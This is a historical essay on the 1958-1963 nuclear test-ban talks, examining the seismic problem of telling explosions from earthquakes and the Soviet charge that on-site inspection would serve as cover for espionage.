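# Soviet objections to on-site nuclear test inspection as espionage

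## What on-site inspection meant in the test-ban talks

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a treaty ending all nuclear weapon tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. They could not agree about on-site inspection, in which a team would visit the place of a suspicious event to establish whether it was a nuclear test. The United States and the United Kingdom would not sign a full ban without such visits to Soviet territory. For much of the period, the Soviet government called these visits a cover for espionage.

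Alarm over radioactive fallout had led the three governments to negotiate. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. But a government that kept testing in secret while its rivals stopped could gain an advantage in weapon design, so the Western powers wanted a way to check compliance before they gave up their own tests.

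Checking for most kinds of nuclear test looked manageable. An explosion in the open air sends out a pressure wave and a radio pulse, and it leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect days later. The sound of an underwater explosion carries for thousands of kilometres. But if testers bury the device deeply enough, the debris stays in the rock and the only signal to reach distant instruments is a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce. The United States showed that a test could be contained this way on 19 September 1957 with Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot in Nevada (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), it was the first underground nuclear explosion to contain its radioactive products completely.

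### Detecting an event and identifying it

Monitoring underground tests involves both detection, which means noticing and locating an event, and identification, which means telling an explosion from an earthquake. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection*, based the American case for inspection on this distinction. He argued that instruments could detect and locate significant underground events but also picked up many shallow earthquakes, and that most of the records "could be from either earthquakes or explosions."

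In 1958 scientists on both sides accepted only the direction of first motion as a way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first jolt upward. An earthquake is a slip along a fault that pushes some of the surrounding rock and pulls the rest, so at some stations the ground first drops. A handful of well-placed stations could in principle distinguish the two, but the first jolt from a small event is faint, and the constant background trembling of the ground can swamp it. An earthquake whose downward readings are lost in this noise can't be ruled out as an explosion.

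The scientists who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 estimated that, even with a large new network of monitoring stations, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would look like underground explosions of about five kilotons. They based this estimate on a single underground test, Rainier. The United States conducted more underground tests that October, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that the proposed network would reliably identify events only from about 20 kilotons upward, rather than from five as the scientists had thought.

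Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes a meeting late in 1959 at which Soviet and American seismologists argued over the new records. The Americans related seismic magnitude M to explosive yield Y, in kilotons, by the formula M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists excluded readings they thought unreliable and got M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion log Y is zero, so the first formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the second 4.2. This difference of about half a unit matters because small earthquakes vastly outnumber larger ones. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide exceeded the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists concluded that 3,000 did.

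Each side's estimates supported its government's position. American physicists also worried that a bomb fired in a large underground cavity might produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, though an official American panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, the number had turned out to be approximately zero. Nobody in Geneva could have shown that in 1959, and the Soviet delegates, who insisted that identification was easy, relied more on theory than on measurements.

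### From a tremor to a drill hole

The experts' conference, which ran from 1 July to 21 August 1958, designed the system that diplomats then argued over for three years. Its basic unit was the control post, a fixed, staffed station inside a country with seismic and other instruments to record possible tests. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of the conference for readers in American intelligence, reports that the Western delegation calculated that detecting tests down to one kiloton worldwide would take about 650 posts, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100. They agreed on a system intended to detect tests down to five kilotons, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Posts in earthquake-prone areas would be about 1,000 kilometres apart. Each post would need about 30 specialists, and between 15 and 20 posts would be on Soviet soil.

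The Soviet delegates asked why existing seismic stations could not do the monitoring. The Western experts answered that a suspect state could not be the sole keeper of its own records, because someone at a station could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires so that an upward first motion was recorded as a downward one.

If the posts recorded a tremor, the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, would reach each post at a slightly different time, and analysts would use those times to locate the source. The experts expected to place most events of five kilotons or more within a radius of about five miles, an area of nearly 80 square miles (about 200 square kilometres). *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) put the area a team would have to search at forty to eighty square miles, and noted that San Francisco covers 44.6.

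Next, the event had to qualify for inspection. The Soviet side wanted to rule events out early. Under criteria it proposed in February 1960, inspectors could inspect an event only if the stations had narrowed its location to an area of 200 square kilometres. They could not inspect it if the source lay more than 60 kilometres deep, if it lay under the ocean and had made no underwater sound, or if analysts established within 48 hours that it was the foreshock or aftershock of an earthquake. The Western powers preferred to leave every event open to inspection unless the instruments positively showed that it was an earthquake.

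Gnome, a three-kiloton American explosion in a New Mexico salt dome in December 1961, gave the Western side some support. Seismologists working from the records placed it so far from its true position that the site fell outside the 200-square-kilometre area. They also estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. The Soviet criteria would have classified it as an earthquake.

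The two sides also disagreed about who would decide when to inspect. In 1958 the Western delegates wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted an international control commission to decide each case separately, with a veto for every member. The Soviet Union later dropped its demand for a veto. From 1960 the argument shifted to an annual quota, and by March 1961 the United States was asking for twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which was offering three.

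A team would set out only after all this. Kennedy said that scientists, by "studying the rocks and the radioactivity and by drilling holes," could find out with satisfactory certainty whether an explosion had taken place. Scoville thought the job would be very difficult. The radioactive material from a deep test would sit in a small volume of rock far below the surface, so the team would first look for signs of the people who had put it there: recently used mine shafts or tunnels, excavations, supplies, instruments. These would stand out in empty country but might look like ordinary activity in an inhabited district. If suspicion remained high and the team had located the spot closely, it might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample, the only real proof. Thomas Poulter of the Stanford Research Institute, one of 31 seismologists whom a Senate committee consulted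 in 1958, believed that miners could work within 100 feet of a nuclear shot without detecting radioactivity.

So Kennedy seems to have been too confident, at least about small tests that were deliberately hidden. Scoville still judged the system adequate because he saw it chiefly as a deterrent. If inspectors visited every unidentified event above five kilotons and a random selection of smaller ones, a government planning a secret test could never be sure they would miss it.

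### The Soviet position, 1958 to 1963

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided the Soviet position throughout the talks. Andrei Gromyko was his foreign minister, Semyon Tsarapkin his chief negotiator in Geneva and Anatoly Dobrynin his ambassador in Washington from 1962. John F. Kennedy became U.S. president in January 1961, with Dean Rusk as secretary of state. Arthur Dean led the American delegation in Geneva under Kennedy. Llewellyn Thompson was the U.S. ambassador in Moscow until 1962 and then advised the president on Soviet affairs.

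The Soviet government at first accepted on-site inspection. At the 1958 conference, its delegates kept putting off mentioning inspection in writing, then agreed to include it in the conclusions on the control system. Scoville called this perhaps their most important political concession. This acceptance continued after diplomatic talks opened on 31 October 1958 and lasted a little over three years. Tsarapkin's criteria of February 1960 and the later offer of three inspections a year would have been pointless if Moscow had meant to admit no inspectors.

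The Soviet Union reversed its position on 28 November 1961, three months after it had resumed testing and ended a moratorium that dated from 1958. When the Geneva talks reopened that day, its delegation proposed a new draft agreement. (Some sources give 27 November, the date in the title of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet draft agreement concerning discontinuance of nuclear and thermonuclear weapons tests* (1961).) The draft would have immediately banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with a moratorium on underground tests until the parties agreed on a control system. In a speech of 29 May 1962, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Full Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962), Dean said the draft had dropped the international control posts, any Soviet obligation to a control commission, and the inspectors' right to enter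 Soviet territory an agreed number of times a year. Each state would rely on what diplomats came to call national technical means, the instruments it runs itself from outside the other's territory.

On 2 February 1962 the Soviet Union carried out an unannounced underground test in East Kazakhstan, and the US Atomic Energy Commission reported the explosion the same day. That spring, Tsarapkin told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that this undercut the American claim that national detection systems were inadequate. It was a fair debating point, but this test was easy to identify. The Americans put the yield at 40 to 50 kilotons, and the region had few earthquakes. Kennedy readily granted that seismic instruments could identify a test like that. A test of a few kilotons in Kamchatka, where earthquakes are frequent, would be much harder to identify.

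By the end of March 1962, Moscow was refusing all on-site inspection. Kennedy cited Gromyko's broadcast on United Nations radio on 27 March as the plainest statement of this refusal, and two days later he accurately told the American public that Moscow now opposed "any inspection at all." On 16 April, however, eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee proposed a compromise, and on 19 April the Soviet government accepted their memorandum as a basis for talks. From spring to autumn it still refused any inspection that it did not have the right to turn down. A speaker in the United Nations First Committee later that year described the Soviet position with some sympathy, saying that national stations would report to an international scientific commission and that a state might invite the commission in under certain circumstances. Dean was scathing about the invitation, and his objection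 is hard to answer: a government that had just tested in secret would never ask inspectors to the site.

On 27 August 1962 the Western powers offered a choice of two treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other exempted underground tests and needed no inspectors. Moscow rejected the first as an opening for spies and the second because it let underground testing continue.

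The Cuban missile crisis followed in October, and on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, again accepting inspection in principle, at two or three visits a year. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December and released in January, Kennedy (1963) welcomed the principle but disputed the number. Khrushchev believed Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister that the United States might settle for between two and four. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev answered on 7 January 1963 that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had consented to his quota "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences." He had returned to roughly the figure of early 1961 without conceding the technical argument.

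The two sides did not close the gap over the number of inspections. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but the Soviet side did not move. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report of April 1963, says Khrushchev hinted that he might withdraw even the offer of two or three.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea, and for the first time he did not ask for an accompanying moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and, after a last American attempt at a comprehensive ban, worked from the limited Western draft that the Soviet Union had rejected the previous summer. They initialled the text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).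 The treaty prohibited an underground explosion only if its radioactive debris spread beyond the borders of the state that fired it. It provided for no control posts, commission or inspectors. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests by six countries over the next three decades.

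## The Soviet charge that inspection was spying

The Soviet government was calling inspection a cover for intelligence work well before it refused all inspectors in March 1962, though at first it aimed the charge at disarmament plans in general. On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev presented the United Nations General Assembly with a plan under which every state would abolish its armed forces within four years and keep only lightly armed police. The accompanying *Declaration of the Soviet Government on General and Complete Disarmament* (1959) named control as one of the chief obstacles in almost fourteen years of talks. It favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed letting control bodies collect intelligence on armaments while no disarmament was taking place. Khrushchev told the Assembly that in an atmosphere of mutual suspicion, no state could disclose its military secrets without harming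 its own security.

Khrushchev explained the point more fully on 27 July 1961 to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961), the Soviet record of the meeting, shows that he spent much of it on the threat of war over Berlin before turning to disarmament. He said that if governments set up monitoring everywhere first and disarmed only afterwards, the monitoring would be "nothing other than intelligence." He argued that each stage of disarmament should have its own monitoring, and that nobody should "poke his nose" into the next stage.

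Khrushchev then gave a reason unrelated to bombing targets. The Americans would see what the Soviet Union had and "possibly think that you have less" than they had thought, which would push them to abandon disarmament. In this translation, "you" means the Americans, who would discover that they were behind. But "you have" and "we have" differ by one letter in Russian (*u vas*, *u nas*), and a slip would reverse the meaning. The Americans would then discover that the Soviet Union had less than they had feared, and would see no need to bargain. The reversed version fits the real balance of missiles in 1961 better, though nothing in the record shows that anyone made such a slip. In both versions, Khrushchev was worried that the Americans would get the information while they could still abandon disarmament.

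Khrushchev made the charge most sharply on 10 July 1962, at a disarmament congress in Moscow. He said the American control proposal would create a "legalised system of international espionage for the benefit of a potential aggressor." Rusk complained about the speech to Dobrynin two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962). Rusk said inspection could not really produce espionage and the question had nothing to do with the techniques of modern war. Dobrynin admitted that Moscow had changed its position a year earlier because its security was involved, but did not say exactly what was in danger. He asked why Washington insisted on inspection when it could already detect Soviet tests from neighbouring countries, and said this insistence only made his government more suspicious.

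### The argument in four premises

Put together, these statements make an argument with four premises:

1. Inspectors learn more than whether the host is keeping the treaty.
2. What they learn would help a country that meant to attack the Soviet Union.
3. The Soviet Union loses more by such disclosure than the United States does.
4. Instruments outside Soviet territory are enough to police a test ban.

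If the first three premises are true, inspection would make the Soviet Union somewhat less secure, and the right to send its own inspectors to Nevada would not make up for the loss. The fourth premise rules out any benefit that might justify that loss. Without the fourth premise, it follows only that inspection would reduce Soviet security, and a government that wanted a treaty might accept this, as Khrushchev was ready to do whenever he offered a quota of visits.

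Soviet officials also argued that if inspection was useless for verification, the Americans must want it for something else. This follows only if the Americans themselves believed that outside instruments were enough. Dobrynin told Rusk that even American scientists were now convinced of this. Rusk replied that they were not, because the latest results applied only to certain kinds of event, and he suggested that scientists from both countries discuss the question. An honest disagreement about seismology would explain the American demand as well as espionage would. In the spring of 1962 the United States had also offered to reduce the possible number of visits to the Soviet heartland, where earthquakes are rare, which would have been an odd concession if its main aim was espionage.

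The Soviet side defended the fourth premise poorly. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1962) shows that in Geneva on 9 April 1962, Tsarapkin cited British newspaper reports and an article by L. Don Leet, a Harvard geologist, to show that national instruments were sufficient. He dismissed another meeting of experts as a "diversionary manoeuvre." Dean pointed out that Moscow had still endorsed international control in July 1961, but by November, after resuming testing, was saying that science had made such control unnecessary. No Soviet scientist, he said, had described the breakthrough. He added that a Soviet statement of 3 April had discussed detecting and recording explosions but never identifying them.

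The timing suggests that Moscow adopted the technical claim to support a decision it had made on other grounds, as does Dobrynin's remark about security. But the claim could still have been true, since the number of earthquakes that seismologists could not distinguish from explosions later fell much further than Dean's side expected.

The third premise is harder to find in Soviet statements of the time. In 1959 Khrushchev said that *no* state could safely disclose its secrets, and the declaration called talk of Soviet weakness absurd. But if disclosure hurts both sides equally, mutual inspection looks like a fair exchange. The objection therefore held only if the Soviet Union had more to lose, which its leaders were too proud to say. Two Soviet foreign ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), finally said so in *Verification*. They wrote that the military balance of the 1950s and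 1960s did not favour the Soviet Union, so it was "only logical" for Moscow to keep inspectors from gathering intelligence while nobody was disarming.

The Americans also had secrets to protect. *The politics of verification* (Krass, 1985) quotes William Colby, a former head of the CIA, as doubting that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. So the premise has to be about which side would lose more from inspection.

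### Four complaints under one word

Soviet officials used the word "espionage" for at least four complaints. Each depends on different premises, and a treaty would have to address each differently.

The most literal complaint was that intelligence officers would pose as inspectors. This depends on premise 2, that the information would help an attacker. It needs only a weak form of premise 1, since a visit only has to give a determined spy the chance to look around. The complaint does not apply to honest inspectors. A treaty could partly address it by drawing inspectors from neutral countries or by letting the host reject individuals.

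A more serious complaint was that honest inspectors would pick up collateral information, meaning whatever they learned beyond whether the treaty was being kept. A seismologist on the way to a suspected test site would see an airfield beside the road. Vetting inspectors would not prevent this, because the seismologist has done nothing wrong, so the treaty would have to limit where teams went and what they carried. This complaint depends on premise 2 and on the strongest form of premise 1. It also needs premise 3 to explain why seeing American airfields in return would not make up for what the Soviet Union revealed.

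Khrushchev's offers to McCloy in July 1961 suggest that he could tolerate some such exposure and that, at least then, missiles were the secret he most wanted to protect. He was willing to have inspectors at rail junctions, highways, ports and airfields as a safeguard against surprise attack, but he would not let anyone near Soviet missiles and launch pads while the United States kept bases on foreign territory.

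Another complaint was that even a small, honest disclosure could do harm if it came before disarmament, while the other side still had its weapons and could back out. This complaint also depends on premises 1 and 2, but only until all armies are gone, because after that nobody has the means to use the information in an attack.

Khrushchev was talking about general disarmament when he made this complaint to McCloy, and it applies less well to a test ban. He held that each stage should have its own monitoring, and under that rule inspections for a test ban could have been limited to tests. He had also told the General Assembly in 1959 that a test ban should not wait for the larger plan. A defender of the Soviet position could correctly point out that a test ban destroys no weapons, so every inspector would be entering a fully armed country. But this matters only if a team looking for a test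 would also learn about the weapons, so the complaint about timing depends on the one about collateral information.

The last complaint was that inspection would give foreigners authority on Soviet soil. The 1959 declaration used the example of nuclear materials, which the same plants can use for power or for bombs. Foreign controllers would need access to a very large number of plants to be sure that nobody was diverting the materials. The Soviet government called this "a sort of foreign trusteeship over a large sector of the country's economy."

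The complaint about sovereignty is, strictly speaking, separate from the charge of espionage. A government can object to foreign officials exercising powers on its territory even if they learn nothing, so the complaint doesn't need premises 1 to 3. It does rely on premise 4, because any loss of sovereignty is needless if outside instruments can verify compliance with the ban. Otherwise, the government has to weigh the loss against the treaty. The loss would also have been far smaller under a test ban, with its few control posts and yearly visits, than under international control of the nuclear industry.

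Soviet leaders also cared about who would run an international body. Khrushchev asked McCloy whether the West would ever allow a UN Secretary-General from a socialist country, and said it would consider the idea heresy. He wanted the socialist states to share equally in running such organisations. He expected the West to dominate "international" control, though it may have sounded impartial in Washington.

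### Open Skies and the U-2

The Soviet suspicion had some basis in experience. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over their territory and exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. He offered the plan, which became known as Open Skies, as a way to reduce the fear of surprise attack, but Moscow refused it.

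Krass argues that the proposal was both an arms control measure and an intelligence measure of the highest importance. Documents from the period show that American leaders sincerely feared a Soviet surprise attack, and that by 1955 the United States had the weapons for a counterforce attack, meaning one that targets the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. But it lacked accurate and complete information about where the targets were. The Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the attack, had a fast-growing target list and poor intelligence on much of it. The photographs that reassured Washington that no attack was coming would also have shown American bombers where their targets were.

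Soviet leaders saw this at the time. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that Moscow refused because the United States could have used the locations of Soviet strategic sites to aim its weapons better and, with many times more weapons than the Soviet Union, might then have been able to carry out a disarming first strike. Soviet planes over Nebraska would have gathered the same kind of information, but Moscow had so few weapons that it could have done much less with it.

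The first three premises are well supported for Open Skies. They apply less clearly to a test-ban inspection, because the inspection team would have searched only the area around a suspicious tremor, whereas Open Skies would have exposed the whole country from the air.

From 1956 the CIA photographed Soviet territory without permission from the U-2, a spy plane built to cruise above the reach of Soviet fighters. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. American officials first said that the plane had been studying the weather. They had to drop that story when the Soviet Union revealed that it had captured the pilot alive, and Eisenhower then took responsibility.

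The episode made the fear of disguised inspectors easier to believe, since an American agency had used scientific research as a cover for spying. Khrushchev did not blame the president. In the *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), from the day before his remarks on monitoring, he called the flight the affair of Allen Dulles, then head of the CIA, and said that Eisenhower had chivalrously taken everything on himself. He thought Eisenhower had sincerely wanted disarmament but had not understood the need to consider another country's interests. If Khrushchev meant this, an American president's good faith could not have reassured him about inspection, because the agencies under that president might still exploit the access a treaty gave them.

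Neither Open Skies nor the U-2 affair explains why Moscow turned against inspection when it did. Moscow accepted inspection three years after Open Skies and did not abandon that position until about a year and a half after the U-2 affair. Kokeyev and Androsov describe a slower process in which Western governments' continued insistence on inspection led to distrust, which hardened into "a stable bias against on-site inspection." In their view, the harder one side pushed, the more the other resisted. Dobrynin had told Rusk much the same in 1962.

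### Control first or disarmament first

The Western answer in principle was that a promise to disarm means little if nobody can check it. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued about this since 1946. In June of that year Bernard Baruch, for the United States, proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with a control system that would be working before his country gave up its weapons. Five days later Gromyko proposed banning the weapons first and working out enforcement afterwards. Krass thinks that both sides held their positions sincerely but also used the dispute to stall when it suited them.

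In April 1962, Dean told Tsarapkin that Moscow knew the Western powers had not tested during the moratorium because the United States was an open society, but that they could not know the same about the Soviet Union. The moratorium had then ended when the Soviet Union began a test series without warning. Tsarapkin replied that Eisenhower had already declared in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. This was true, but if anything it supports Dean's argument, because neither government felt bound by an unwritten pledge.

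In a passage Krass quotes, Tsarapkin expressed the Soviet view by comparing the test-ban talks to a quarrel over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in moth-balls while the bear was still alive in the woods. Krass finds some merit in this. He argues that once the hunters have the skin, both have an interest in preserving it as well as they can. But his argument assumes that both want it preserved. A state that planned to test in secret would be happy with poor control, and the Western powers were worried about such a state.

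According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1041st Meeting* (1959), one delegate proposed that governments settle the technical details of control in advance and hold that agreement in readiness until a disarmament agreement came into force. The delegate argued that nobody could call this espionage, even in the existing atmosphere of distrust. That seems right, since no inspections would take place in the meantime. But the proposal settles only what governments should negotiate first, and the Soviet Union also objected to what inspectors would see once they arrived.

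Khrushchev promised full control with full disarmament. He told the General Assembly that when no state had weapons to raise against another, states would "have nothing to hide from each other" and the controllers could be as zealous as they liked. He told McCloy that inspectors could then go anywhere, with no veto. In Krass's judgment, most American negotiators considered full disarmament about as achievable as an anti-gravity machine. The offer fit the rest of Khrushchev's argument, but it postponed unrestricted inspection until that disarmament was achieved.

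Khrushchev conceded to McCloy that nuclear bombs are easy to hide and that one side could deceive the other. He proposed destroying the missiles, aircraft, submarines and bases that could deliver them, so that hidden bombs would be useless. But someone would then have to make sure that neither side had kept a few missiles. Later in 1961, McCloy asked for checks that the forces each side retained during disarmament did not exceed the agreed levels. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, refused. He wrote that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments."

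## What an inspection team could have learned

In his 29 March 1962 statement of the American case for inspection, Kennedy called Soviet fears of espionage "wholly unjustified". He said nobody interested in espionage would go about it under the limits in the Western draft treaty, which he listed. Staff at the control posts would be under Soviet supervision at all times and could go nowhere without Soviet approval. Inspection teams would work under constant Soviet observation and carry out only technical tasks. They would do most of this work in earthquake regions, far from military and industrial centres, in an area no larger than one part in 2,000 of Soviet territory in any year. Occasional air-sampling flights would use Soviet planes.

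Rusk had given the Geneva committee more detail six days earlier. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarised Rusk's speech and found it convincing. Rusk said that Moscow would approve the site of every control post, and that Soviet citizens would fill a third of the technical jobs and all the auxiliary ones. An inspection team would go only to a place already identified from seismograph readings. It would use Soviet transport, carry specified equipment and travel with Soviet observers.

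### One part in 2,000

The Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres. One part in 2,000 of that is 11,200 square kilometres, the area of a square about 106 kilometres on each side.

Kennedy did not show how he got the figure, but it fits the American quota of twenty visits a year. In March 1961 James Fisk, who led a panel of scientists and officials, told McCloy in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that the control system might locate an event in the interior of a continent to within 200 to 500 square kilometres. Twenty searches of that size would cover 4,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, and the larger total is just under Kennedy's ceiling. But the panel expected a larger search area for events on the coast, and two of the three regions it named as highly seismic, Kamchatka and Sakhalin, lie on the Pacific. The ceiling would therefore hold only if the treaty limited the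 area of each search as well as the number of visits.

If the Soviet Union had a hundred secret bases scattered at random across its territory, the chance that any of them fell inside a search area in a given year would be about one in twenty. By this estimate, Kennedy was right, and inspection would have been a very poor way to look for bases.

Neither military bases nor earthquakes are distributed at random. Much of the seismic territory was remote, as Kennedy said, but remote areas could still contain military sites. Kamchatka, for example, had a submarine base near Petropavlovsk and the range where Soviet test missiles came down.

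The Americans would also have had some choice about where to go. Dean told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that under the earlier Western proposals the other nuclear side always had the right to initiate an inspection. Fisk's panel estimated that, even with the complete system, between 30 and 60 seismic events larger than a 20-kiloton test would go unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. With twenty visits available, the United States could have favoured the events nearest to something it wanted to see. Finkelstein saw a similar danger in plans to inspect a country zone by zone, since governments with good intelligence would try to influence which zones were selected. Test-ban inspectors would have had a much narrower choice, because they could visit only the sites of seismic events.

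### The journey and the search

Kennedy's fraction counts only the ground that teams would search and leaves out what they would pass on the way. A team bound for the Pamirs, the third seismic region on the panel's list, would have landed at an airfield and gone on by rail or road. It could have noted the aircraft beside the runway, the freight on the railway and the condition of the bridges. Western diplomats already made such notes from train windows, but the Soviet Union closed large areas to foreigners, and inspectors investigating an earthquake might have entered one of them.

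Soviet escorts could have prevented much of this by choosing the route, travelling at night or moving equipment out of sight. But these precautions take time, and a team looking for a hidden test needs to arrive quickly. American officials had understood this before the Geneva talks began. The National Security Council had received papers from a secret study of how to monitor a test ban (Lay, 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). In one of them Scoville, then the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, wrote that a team would have to reach the area before the testers removed their instruments. It would fly low, follow roads and car tracks, inspect any unusual activity and, if justified, question local people.

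The physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe explained in another of these papers that the search had to be so thorough because the team would need to find a tunnel entrance within the five-mile radius that the seismic signals gave. The entrance might be a hole six feet wide that the testers had since covered. They concluded that a good chance of proof required "broad access." Fisk's panel later thought that success would depend largely on the team's persistence.

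An inspector who is good at finding a concealed test will also notice other things. Someone who asks villagers about strange lorries will hear about the army's lorries too. And if an escort turns the team away from a side road, the team can't tell whether the road leads to a barracks or a test shaft, so the more freedom escorts have to protect unrelated secrets, the easier it is to hide a violation.

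Drilling would have revealed less. Finkelstein cites testimony to Congress that fully covering a suspected 1.7-kiloton explosion would take 63 holes, each 1,200 feet deep, or about 23 kilometres of drilling in total. The work would have kept foreigners in the district for a long time, but at a spot only a few hundred feet across.

If the drill struck fresh radioactive debris, the samples would contain real military secrets about the bomb's design. American laboratories studied debris from Soviet tests to work out each bomb's materials and geometry. The 1958 study raised the same concern about American and British weapons. It noted that American law classified their debris because it could reveal their design, and it proposed limiting the analysis to measurements that showed how fresh the debris was. So American officials accepted that checking compliance could also expose secrets about their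 own bombs. But a host that obeyed the treaty did not face this danger, because a drill could find fresh debris only if the host had broken the treaty.

Control posts would have let foreigners observe the country for longer than any inspection team could. By 1962 the Western powers had discussed putting 19 of them on Soviet soil. The experts had suggested 30 specialists per post in 1958. With a third of them Soviet, about 380 foreigners would have lived in the country all year. They could not have travelled freely, but they would have had instruments. The American detection stations of 1958 recorded radio signals around the clock, on frequencies up to 5 megahertz, to catch the pulse from a bomb. A post with aerials and trained radio operators would probably have needed little extra equipment to listen to military traffic. Scoville noticed that Soviet delegates at the 1958 conference were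 very sensitive to Western proposals for detecting high-altitude explosions by radio, and thought they probably feared that the methods would be used for intelligence. They were just as wary of sampling aircraft, and Western delegates privately assured them that nobody wanted unrestricted flights over their country.

### What American officials expected to gain

Scoville had described the American expectation that spring in his contribution to the 1958 study. He wrote that stations and mobile teams inside the Soviet Union would "greatly increase our overt and covert intelligence collection capabilities" against many other Soviet activities. He called this a bonus that did not in itself justify the system. The stations and teams would help with economic intelligence, early warning of an attack and order of battle, meaning which units an enemy has and where they are.

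A senior CIA official expected inspection to yield military information unrelated to testing, including order of battle, which an attacker would want to know. This is better evidence for the Soviet charge than anything Tsarapkin produced in Geneva.

The system Scoville envisioned was much bigger than the one Kennedy defended. The study proposed about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China. It estimated that teams would investigate about 300 events a year if the treaty covered explosions down to one kiloton, or 35 if it covered only those above five kilotons. Sampling aircraft might have had to fly over Soviet territory and refuel at Soviet bases. By 1962 the Western powers were asking for at most twenty visits and had agreed to use Soviet planes. These concessions reduced the intelligence bonus, and Washington made them anyway, which suggests that gathering intelligence was not its main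 purpose.

Scoville did not estimate how large the bonus would be. The word "covert" is suggestive because it appears in a sentence about stations and inspection teams. He also expected the CIA to try to expand its clandestine work during a test ban, partly by recruiting informants who could warn of secret tests. But he did not write that inspectors would recruit these informants, or that the CIA planned to place its own officers among the inspectors.

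Fisk's panel, which also included Scoville, listed nine considerations for policy, the seventh being "the degree of access provided by the control measures." The panel thus treated access as separate from catching violations, but its report covered only the first five considerations and did not assess the value of access. It did expect intelligence to help the inspectors, because it thought a team with a tip about a particular place would search much harder.

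The panel also mentioned a far more intrusive measure to prevent nuclear tests in space, in which inspectors would examine every space vehicle before launch and perhaps take it apart to look for nuclear material. The panel saw "many obvious political difficulties" in this. The Soviet Union launched its spacecraft on rockets it had developed from an intercontinental missile, so such an inspection could have taken foreigners right up to the missile. Kennedy's 1962 list includes no such measure, but a Soviet official could reasonably have wondered where inspection would stop.

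The Americans admitted none of this in public. On 29 May 1962 Dean told the Geneva committee that, after so many compromises, the control system had "no potential whatsoever" for Western intelligence operations. He overstated the case, since the compromises had greatly reduced the potential Scoville saw in 1958 but hardly eliminated it. At the same meeting Joseph Godber, the British delegate, more cautiously suggested looking for safeguards that would assure Moscow that inspection did not endanger its security. By February 1963 Dean had moved closer to Godber's view. According to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he said the two sides ought to be able to solve the problem of "so-called espionage" on inspection trips to their mutual satisfaction.

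Soviet delegates did little to help anyone design such safeguards. In the spring of 1962 they told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, without elaborating, that their government had excluded inspection teams "for reasons of national security." A treaty could have barred inspectors from certain kinds of sites only if the Soviet government had been willing to specify which kinds it wanted to protect.

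### Whether an attacker could have used it

Anything extra that inspectors learned would not necessarily have made an attack on the Soviet Union easier. Finkelstein, writing in November 1962, accepted that some kinds of inspection would reveal strategically important information. Inspectors checking a limit on missiles would have to visit launching sites, and those guarding against surprise attack would need to know precisely where forces were. Test ban inspectors would need to do neither. They would go to the sites of earth tremors, which would be near missile bases only by coincidence.

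Finkelstein also argued that the value of a secret depends on what the other side already knows. The U-2 had apparently photographed a good deal, and he thought some American satellites were probably doing the same. The United States had in fact been recovering film from its Corona satellites since August 1960. If photographs already showed an airfield, a seismologist who later drove past it would have added little to an American target list.

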